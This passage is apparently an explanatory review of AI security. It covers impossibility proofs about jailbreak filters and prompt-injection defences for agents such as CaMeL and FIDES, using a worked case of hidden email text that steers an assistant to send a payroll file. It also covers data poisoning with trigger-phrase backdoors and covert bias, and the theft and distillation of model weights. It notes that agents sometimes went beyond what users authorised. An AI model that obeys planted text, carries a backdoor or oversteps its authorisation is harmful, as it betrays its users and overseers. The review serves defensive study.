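The most publicized impossibility result is by Apostol Vassilev of NIST and appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. In a press release the following month, NIST said the proof implied that there would always be a way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules. The proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

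Chaitin's version resembles an old paradox about "the smallest whole number that nobody can describe in fewer than twenty words". That phrase describes the number in only thirteen words. Chaitin replaced English descriptions with computer programs. A short program can produce a string of a million zeros by printing "0" a million times. Most strings of a million random digits have no program much shorter than the string itself.

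Vassilev starts with a policy and the set of prompts that it "deems unacceptable and blocks". This set is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence. He then takes a checker, a program that verifies proofs, and considers this statement about a blocked prompt x:

every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits.

There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so for infinitely many blocked prompts x, every program that outputs x is longer than n bits. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this for some x, with n equal to one million. A search program could then go through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found such an x, and output it. The search program must contain n, which takes 20 bits, and instructions that are the same for every n. If the instructions take 10,000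 bits, a program of 10,020 bits outputs x, but the checker has verified that every program that outputs x is longer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so a checker that accepts only correct proofs cannot verify such a proof for any x.

This argument is sound, and it is essentially Chaitin's. But it does not support Vassilev's further conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and get the system to produce harmful output. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs x, not whether x is harmful. A filter does not need to know this length to block x, and every x in the proof is a prompt that the policy already blocks.

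The theorem applies even to a filter that refuses everything, because the set of prompts it blocks is infinite. There are infinitely many true statements about the description length of those prompts that no checker can verify, but the filter still lets nothing through. A more useful example is an automated museum guide that gives staff-written answers to 1,000 approved questions and refuses all others. The theorem applies to it too, but no prompt can make it explain how to build a bomb.

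Real systems accept only prompts of limited length, and Vassilev gives a second proof for them. In one of its two cases, short programs can output all the blocked prompts, so the statement about description length is false. The checker rightly fails to verify it, and Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify, so a false one does not satisfy it. A more basic difficulty is that if each prompt of limited length is either harmful or not, a complete list of the harmful ones exists in principle. Vassilev rightly notes that no organisation could ever write it out, but that is a practical obstacle, not a logical one.

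No published criticism of the proof seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The conclusion people commonly draw from it may still be true of today's general-purpose chatbots, since AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. That evidence comes from attacks and does not depend on the theorem. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep looking for new attacks and to limit the damage they can do, does not depend on it either.

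### What a perfect gatekeeper has to refuse

The theory of computation does support a related claim, with a different conclusion. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each program may run. Programs must never perform one forbidden action, which the paper calls opening the safe.

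A program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unsolved, states that no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper that could certify it as safe would have proved the conjecture. More generally, a program can run any computation and open the safe when it finishes. Such a program is safe only if the computation never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish, so no method can certify every safe program.

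A gatekeeper that watches a program run can catch every violation when it happens, but it cannot identify every safe program in advance. If it must never admit an unsafe program, it has to reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows that a rulebook of n bits that admits only safe programs must exclude a safe program about n bits long. Perfect security is therefore possible here, but only if some harmless programs are refused.

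How much this matters in practice is a separate question. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the troublesome cases were not typical, and somebody had to design them. Limiting how long programs may run also removes the logical obstacle, because the gatekeeper can run each program for that long and see what happens. But a gatekeeper that is always right must then spend almost the whole time limit on some programs, so it cannot be much faster than the programs it checks. Ball and colleagues' fast filters face a similar limit.

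### The defence trilemma

A filter that rewrites suspicious prompts instead of refusing them has its own impossibility theorem. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a defence D that turns each prompt x into another prompt D(x) before the model sees it. A function f scores how badly the model would behave on a prompt, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold. They prove that D cannot have all three of these properties:

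- Continuity: similar prompts produce similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- Completeness: after rewriting, every prompt is safe.

The proof needs the space of prompts to be connected, so that one can move gradually from any prompt to any other, and to contain both safe and unsafe prompts. The simplest such space is a line from 0 to 1. Let a prompt's score be its position, and let the threshold be 0.5. D leaves 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged because they are safe. Because D is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so D fails on that prompt.

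This failure can be harmless. Suppose D moves every prompt above 0.5 down to exactly 0.5. The worst score after rewriting is then 0.5, so if real harm begins at 0.6, the defence works perfectly. Bhatt and colleagues similarly recommend setting the threshold so that a prompt right on it leads to harmless behaviour.

They also prove a stronger result, in which some prompts stay strictly above the threshold. It applies when the score rises steeply at the boundary but changes much more slowly in the directions in which D moves prompts, so that D does little to lower the score. To test the prediction, the team mapped the behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and built a defence that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would lower the score fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells of the map would remain unsafe, and they did. Defences that moved prompts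 towards safety did much better, and the number of unsafe cells fell from 55 to zero as the permitted move grew from one grid step to eight. The theorem does not apply to these defences, because they jump from cell to cell and so are not continuous.

Continuity is a strange requirement for a defence that handles text, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request, and a filter that blocks some prompts and passes others jumps suddenly between the two. Bhatt and colleagues say the theorem does not cover safety training, changes to the model's design, discontinuous defences such as blocklists and discrete classifiers, output filters, combinations of defences, human review, or systems that may reject a prompt. These exclusions cover nearly every safeguard used on commercial chatbots. Yet their introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure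 they study.

One version of the theorem covers finite sets of prompts and does not need continuity. If D leaves safe prompts alone and makes all others safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is true but hardly a limitation, since replacing every harmful prompt with "Hello" would do that. Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically, has checked the theorems, so there is little reason to doubt that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't determine whether the assumptions describe a real chatbot.

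### Security at the expense of usefulness

Four of these theorems have the same structure. Each shows that a particular kind of defence cannot be both perfectly secure and fully useful, in a sense that differs between theorems.

| Theorem | What it covers | "Fully useful" means | A way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Any classifier, on a constructed task | More accurate than the one reliable value allows | Accept 95% accuracy |
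| Time-lock puzzles | Prompt filters that are faster than the model and cannot see inside it | Accepts nearly all innocent prompts | Use a slower filter, or one that sees the model's internals |
| Gatekeeping of programs | Fixed, checkable rules, with no time limit on programs | Admits every safe program | Refuse some safe programs |
| Defence trilemma | Continuous rewriting of prompts | Leaves every safe prompt unchanged | Block unsafe prompts outright |

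The other valid results restrict something else. The concentration theorems apply to data with a particular shape and to classifiers that make some errors. Bastounis and colleagues' theorem limits networks of a fixed size, and the backdoor theorems limit what a buyer can find out about a model.

None of the theorems determines what share of harmless requests a real chatbot would have to refuse to stop every attack. The museum guide refuses nearly everything a visitor could type. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refuse very few harmless requests, but AISI's automated attack got past them. The refusal rate needed lies somewhere between those two and probably varies greatly by task.

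## Can a secure system be built around a model that can be fooled?

An agent's commands take effect only when ordinary software carries them out, and a programmer can make that software refuse. Attackers succeeded against every model in the large prompt-injection competitions, so many security researchers now assume that any model will sometimes be fooled, and they try to limit the damage.

Suppose Ana has an assistant that can read her email and search and send her company's files. She tells it to read a supplier's latest email and send the supplier the requested file. The email asks for the delivery schedule, but an intruder has broken into the supplier's mailbox and added invisible text telling the assistant to send the payroll file to a different address. In an ordinary agent, one model reads both Ana's request and the hidden text, and if it follows the hidden text, it sends the payroll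 file to the intruder.

### Restrict what the assistant can reach

The oldest remedy, least privilege, gives a program only the access it needs for its job. Ana's company could let the assistant open only the supplier folder and send email only to addresses in her contacts. The hidden text may still fool the model, but the command to open the payroll file would fail because the assistant lacks permission.

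*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested this approach by inserting the attacker's command directly into the agent's run, as if the attacker had taken over the model completely. The test therefore does not depend on how easily the model can be fooled. Permissions enforced outside the model stopped every attempt to steal data in four simulated settings.

The attacker can still misuse whatever access remains. For example, the hidden text could get the assistant to send another supplier's price list from the same folder. The assistant also can't help Ana with questions about payroll.

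Permissions can instead vary by task. The model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and the software turns off the rest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, and planted attacks. Restricting the tools cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. But this does little for Ana, because her request needs the tool that sends files.

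### Separate reading from planning

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. One plans, using the user's request and tools, and is never given outside text, which is handled by a second model that has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on a similar principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

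For Ana's request, the planning model might write this plan:

1. Fetch the latest email from the supplier.
2. Ask the reading model which file the email requests.
3. Find that file.
4. Send it to the supplier's address in Ana's contacts.

Ordinary software carries out the plan and passes the reading model's answer from step 2 to step 3 without showing it to the planning model. The hidden text cannot add a fifth step or change the address, because the plan was complete before any model read the email. But it can make the reading model answer "payroll". The assistant then sends the payroll file to the supplier's real address, where the intruder can read it.

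### Track where data came from

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, closes this gap. The planning model writes its plan as a short program. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before every action, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. If the payroll file's record lists only Ana and the personnel department as permitted readers, the interpreter blocks step 4, however persuasive the hidden text was.

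Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, gives each piece of data two labels. One indicates whether the data is trusted, and the other indicates who may read it. Combined data is trusted only if every source is trusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ana and Carla may read another, only Ana may read a summary of both.

The planning model in FIDES works step by step, so it does not need a complete plan in advance. It can see trusted data, but the software replaces untrusted text with a placeholder. If the planning model needs information about that text, it can query an isolated reading model and restrict the output to yes or no, or to a list of options. If the list contains only files meant for this supplier, the reading model cannot return "payroll".

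In tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues found that no genuine attack succeeded against either FIDES or an ordinary agent when the policies were on, so the policies provided the security. With no protection, the ordinary agent completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks and 75% of the office tasks. With the policies on, it completed only 20% and 37%, while FIDES completed 47.6% and 59%. Hiding untrusted text therefore let the agent get more done under the policies in these two settings, though FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent in the travel setting.

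These designs have begun to reach products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, GitHub's command-line coding assistant also has experimental support, so far only for selected tools.

### What the guarantee costs

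Under CaMeL's strict policy, the interpreter rejects any action whose details depend on untrusted data. Ana's assistant could not send even the delivery schedule, because the file's name came from the supplier's email. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks under this policy.

Later tests found much lower task completion rates for CaMeL. In *Twin Agent* (2026), an undefended agent completed 61.9% of tasks, and 41.5% of attacks against it succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent completed 30.9% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own design completed 59. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies on, and a new system called Randori completed about twice as many.

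All three papers propose rivals to CaMeL, so their authors had little reason to make it perform well. *Twin Agent*, for example, allowed it three attempts at a plan instead of the usual ten. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) probably gives a fairer estimate, because it extends CaMeL. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers had turned off CaMeL's policies on data, so these figures measure only the loss from planning without seeing the results.

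They also found that agents that are secure individually may be insecure together. In their demonstration, every agent was running CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained hidden instructions to send a copy to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the database text in its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as the user's request and sent the copy.

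The repair, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass outside text to each other through a separate channel that the planning models cannot read. On the team's benchmark, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were not very strong, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. The repair's design is a better reason to trust it than these results, because it blocks the route by which outside text became an instruction.

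Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planning model has to prepare for whatever might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that these agents needed plans with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo. The paper's agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still display a fake cookie notice and get the agent to click it, because the plan included dealing with cookie notices. A policy on clicks would not help much, since the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

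### Check what leaves

A simpler safeguard is a fixed check on whatever is about to leave the system. Ana's company could block any attachment from the payroll folder going to an outside address.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a check of this kind on a chatbot. They put three secret codes into its instructions and had a second model try to extract them, learning from each round of ten attempts. They made more than 20,000 attacks across nine set-ups. A filter on incoming messages failed in round 39, and rules telling the model never to reveal credentials failed in round 49. The longest-lasting single defence that relied on the model held until round 277. Only two set-ups never leaked, in 15,000 attacks, and both included ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions.

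This result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers counted a leak only if a reply contained an exact piece of the instructions, which is also what the filter looked for, so the filter could hardly fail. As they acknowledge, a reply that encoded or reworded a secret would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, though none scored high enough to have revealed a whole code. The attacker was also the user, so the study did not test attacks hidden in emails. Most of the team works for a company that sells AI security testing.

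Their main recommendation is still sound, because a prompt can't make ordinary code skip a comparison. But the code has to check the right thing. A check on attachments would miss the salaries if the hidden text got the model to copy them into the body of an email. CaMeL and FIDES would catch this, because they apply the payroll file's restrictions to anything a model derives from it.

### Why people approve too much

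The company could also require Ana to approve every email before the assistant sends it. This prevents the attack if she checks the file and the address each time, but people who see many approval requests stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. People may be more careful with their own files than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but that difference does not easily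 explain why refusals declined over a session.

Anthropic now replaces most of these requests by default with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so text hidden in them cannot reach it directly. The check still depends on a model's judgement, and an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes themselves.

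People do pay attention to some questions. The same users who refuse 3% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This suggests that the software should ask rarely, and about things that matter. With labels on the data, it can let Ana's assistant send the delivery schedule without asking her, and ask only when a file would go to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

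### What can still go wrong

CaMeL guarantees that an email cannot make Ana's assistant take an action outside the plan made from her request, or send data to anyone the policy forbids to receive it. This guarantee assumes that the interpreter has no bugs, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the labels and policies are right. Confidential computing (hardware that isolates code and data while they are in use) can make tampering harder.

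The guarantee does not cover whether what the assistant writes is true. If Ana asks for a summary of the supplier's email, hidden text in the email can add a false claim that the supplier has a new bank account, and she may pay the attacker. The attacker can also do harm through permitted actions, such as having the assistant send the supplier an outdated schedule. These designs also do not prevent jailbreaks in which a user asks for dangerous information, because the harm is in the answer itself.

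Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can block direct flows of secret data, but an observer may still learn something about it from which actions the agent takes. Suppose Ana tells the assistant to email the supplier only if the budget exceeds a certain amount. The supplier learns something about the budget from whether an email arrives.

Policies are a weak point because somebody has to write them. A company with hundreds of tools needs a policy for each, and Tallam and Miller warn that the rules will become inconsistent. Microsoft notes that its framework treats a tool's output as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. If the developer forgot to label the tool that opens payroll files, the protection described in Ana's example would be lost. Other systems have language models write the policies. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) describes one, Progent, that can also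 update its policies based on what its tools return, which may let an attacker influence the policies too.

CaMeL also trusts the user's request. If Ana pastes in text from a malicious website, the planning model treats it as part of her request. If she is the thief, she can steal any file that the policy lets her send.

An attacker can also plant text in an agent's memory that may affect a task weeks later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found no benchmark that tests for this. The ordinary software around a model can have flaws too. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's browser extension did not check whether a click came from the user, so another extension could make it read the user's email.

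### Is a restricted agent still useful?

Many people want an agent they can tell to "deal with my inbox", which means acting on requests in the emails, and these designs prevent that. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely concede this. They think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and suggest building agents for narrower jobs instead.

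The usefulness this sacrifices depends on the job. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent needs to see outside data to decide what to do next. Only 5% of the office tasks required this, compared with about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. In one banking task, for instance, the agent must pay a bill by following instructions in a file. But researchers wrote these tasks for a benchmark, and real requests may often be vaguer.

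Another objection is that the best models now resist most attacks without these restrictions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on its latest models with no extra safeguards succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. That may be good enough for drafting replies that Ana will read before sending. But the attackers prepared their attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the new ones, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the new models would resist a determined intruder who wants the payroll file.

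A company can let an open-ended agent work where there is nothing valuable to steal or damage, and use a restricted one for payroll and payments. If Ana wants the assistant to do whatever the supplier's email says, no rule based on where data came from can distinguish the supplier's wishes from the intruder's, because both arrive in the same email. The company can then only limit which actions an email may trigger and have someone phone the supplier to confirm the costly ones.

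## Which tools protect training data, model weights and infrastructure, and where do they stop?

Ana's company can restrict what its assistant does, but it did not collect the model's training data, and it probably does not hold the weights or own the computers that run them. An attacker who reaches any of these can corrupt the model or copy it. Most of the tools that protect them come from ordinary computer security. An auditor can check many of these tools directly, for example by reading a log to see who opened the weights file last week or by verifying a file's signature. Nobody can check in this way whether a model will withstand the next jailbreak.

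### Where the data came from

A provenance record lists the source, collection date and hash of each piece of training data. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single letter in the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

Hashes work well against attacks on datasets that are only lists of links. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of the pictures in either of two large datasets. If the publisher signs a list of hashes, anyone who downloads the pictures later can discard those that have changed. This check also discards pictures that a website changed harmlessly, such as by resizing them. Hashes don't help if a picture was already malicious when the publisher hashed it.

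Developers also filter their data, mostly to remove spam and badly written pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much malicious text would get through if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of websites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a public web crawl had comments. Of the comments they inserted in a simulation, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. The share of all crawled pages that could carry the attacker's text into the training data is therefore

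0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of one modern training set. The estimate assumes the attacker could post on every page with comments, although moderators would delete some of the posts. The same analysis found that online advertisements are a poor route for the attacker because the crawler does not save their text.

### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team, mostly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million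 and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If the attack's success had depended on that share, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the smallest.

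The experiment is strong evidence that adding more clean data does not protect a model, but much weaker evidence that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. A similar backdoor gradually weakened when they continued training on clean data. When they put poisoned examples into the later training instead, the success of a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

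Later work qualifies the figure of 250 documents. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data, which is feasible with automated tools. But the documents in the original experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 comments would probably not be enough. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison also depends on how far its training has progressed.

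Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, which biased the models towards the favoured company. After further training as assistants, the smallest model kept about 40% of this bias, and a model 11 times as large kept less than 15%. This is mildly reassuring, but even the largest models they trained were tiny by commercial standards.

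### Poison that filters cannot find

Filtering looks less promising when poisoned text seems ordinary than when it is visibly strange, like gibberish. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love the United Kingdom and to answer general questions briefly. They deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the country, leaving ordinary text such as "59°" in reply to a question about temperature. Other models trained on the remaining answers still became noticeably pro-British.

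The effect survived all 11 defences the team applied to the data. In one, a language model was given an exact description of the attack and searched for poisoned examples. In another, a language model rewrote every answer. Audits of the trained model sometimes detected a problem, but they did worse when the preference appeared only after a password.

Here the share of poisoned data mattered, not the number of poisoned examples, and most of the tests used data that was entirely poisoned. The attacker is therefore more likely to be a supplier of training data than a stranger who posts on websites. A developer cannot rely on inspecting the supplier's data and has to know who made it and how. For this reason, Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with audits of both the data and the finished model. Voting among separately trained models can certify that a few bad records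 will not change an answer, but it does not help if a supplier has poisoned the whole dataset.

### Reading a privacy guarantee

Even clean data needs protection, because models memorise some of it. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, and therefore how much the model can reveal about that record. A training method M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set R of possible trained models,

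P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R) + δ.

The δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained with an ε of at most 2. Ignoring δ, this means that including a given record makes any outcome of training at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient's record was in the training data. If the model was trained with an ε of 2, no analysis of it can justify raising that estimate above 88%. An attacker who started at 1% could not get above 7%. For the attacker who started at 50%, the ceiling would be 52.5% with an ε of 0.1 and 99.97% with an ε of 8. Real attacks usually fall well short of these ceilings, so a model with a large ε may still leak little, but there is no longer a mathematical guarantee that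 it will.

To train a differentially private model, the developer computes a gradient for each record separately, shrinks any that are too large, and adds random noise to the total. This takes extra computation and makes the model less accurate. Google compared the performance of VaultGemma, a model trained this way, with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the same secret appears in ten sequences, the ε for that secret rises from 2 to 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million, so the guarantee is worthless. For the same reason, differential privacy limits what one poisoned document can do but provides no useful guarantee against 250 of them.

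Programming mistakes can break the guarantee too. In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested a published method with a claimed ε of 0.21 and found that the true value was at least 2.79. Such a test can expose a false claim, but passing it does not prove that the claim is true. That requires checking the proof and the code.

### Guarding the file of weights

A developer can encrypt the weights, let only a few people and programs use them, and require two people to approve every copy. Companies have long protected valuable files this way, but it is awkward for AI developers because researchers want copies to experiment with, and each copy needs guarding. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI locked down the weights of a family of research models, and by July 23 staff had reported that nothing was using them. They later found another version from the same family, which they shut down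 on July 29.

The size of the weights file helps the defender. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy in about 13 minutes. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, the copying would take more than nine days, which gives the owner a good chance of noticing. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. But popular chatbots legitimately send out a lot of data. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends about four terabytes of text, so a thief who controlled its servers could in principle hide the weights among the replies.

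The think tank RAND published the most widely used scale for this kind of security in 2024. It has five levels, each of which should probably stop a particular kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
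| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's report identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The attacks include bribing staff and breaking into buildings as well as hacking, so a developer cannot reach a high security level with software alone. SL5 would require completely isolated networks, hardware designed to keep the weights from leaving, and physical security like that of a military site. RAND thought developers would need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

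Companies rarely say which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that no public statement confirmed this. When Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, it said it aimed to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not sophisticated states.

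If these accounts are still roughly right, a determined state could probably steal the weights of a leading model. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, a group trying to turn the highest security level into a standard companies could adopt. It also reports that the companies' security teams want better protection but are trying not to slow development.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

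A rival can acquire a model's abilities without the weights file by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors to distill them.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. In the same month Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models. OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models.

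Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for these accusations, and the accusers compete with the companies they name. But by Anthropic's figures, the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would not be remarkable for an ordinary customer, so a limit on each account's use is weak protection. Developers therefore look for connections between accounts, such as shared payment details, synchronised activity, or many similar prompts about one valuable skill. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

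Developers can also show only a summary of the model's reasoning or verify customers' identities, though identity checks inconvenience honest users. These measures make copying slower and more expensive but cannot prevent it entirely, because copiers can usually train a model on answers that are good enough to sell.

### When the weights are public

Some developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*. This lets people study the model, adapt it and run it without sending their data to anyone. The developer also loses control over most safeguards, because users can leave out the filters and train away the refusals, and the developer cannot cut off their access. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a repaired version but cannot recall the old one.

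Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives more lasting protection than refusals, because users cannot extract knowledge that the model never acquired. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the data before training models with about 7 billion weights. The protection withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, much more than refusals usually withstand. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a well-funded attacker could train them for longer.

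### Signatures and component lists

Anyone who downloads a model needs to know that they have the right file. A publisher can sign the file's hash with a secret key, and users can check that nobody has changed the file since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a free tool for this in April 2025. Signing costs almost nothing, but it only shows who signed the file. If an attacker steals the publisher's credentials, as may have happened when somebody released the tampered version of Cline, the malicious file can look official. A signature also doesn't reveal a backdoor that a dishonest supplier has hidden in the weights.

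Some older model file formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file, and researchers have found malicious examples on public websites. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the model's numbers and a description of them, which removes this danger without affecting the model's performance.

A component list, often called a bill of materials, records the software libraries, datasets and earlier models used to build a system. When researchers announce a flaw in one of these, the owner can search the list and repair the affected systems quickly. The list has to be accurate, which takes work in a company that changes its software every day. It also does not protect against flaws that nobody has announced.

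### Encrypting data while it is in use

Encryption usually protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps the contents of memory encrypted with a key that even the machine's administrator cannot read. Before sending the model weights, their owner asks the chip for an attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and software the machine is running. The owner releases the key to decrypt the weights only if the statement matches what they expect.

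Confidential computing lets a developer run a model in somebody else's data centre without trusting the staff there. Leading cloud companies already sell it, and the slowdown can be small. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of under 7% for typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on this protection. Battering RAM used a device that cost about $50 to bypass it on Intel and AMD processors. WireTap, which targeted Intel processors, cost less than $1,000. Both worked on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail, which also cost less than $1,000, worked on the newer type as well and extracted keys that the processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine appear protected, and the researchers showed that this also undermines the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

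Intel and AMD said that their products are not designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. That limit is reasonable if the attacker is a remote hacker, but much less reassuring if the owner of the weights is worried about a technician in the data centre or a government that can seize the machines. StackWarp, an attack on AMD processors that researchers at the German centre CISPA announced in January 2026, requires control of the host machine but not physical access. AMD has released a fix for it, but software updates do not fix the physical attacks, which exploit how the memory encryption itself works. For now, confidential computing also needs guards, locked rooms and records of who enters them.

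### The break-in at Hugging Face

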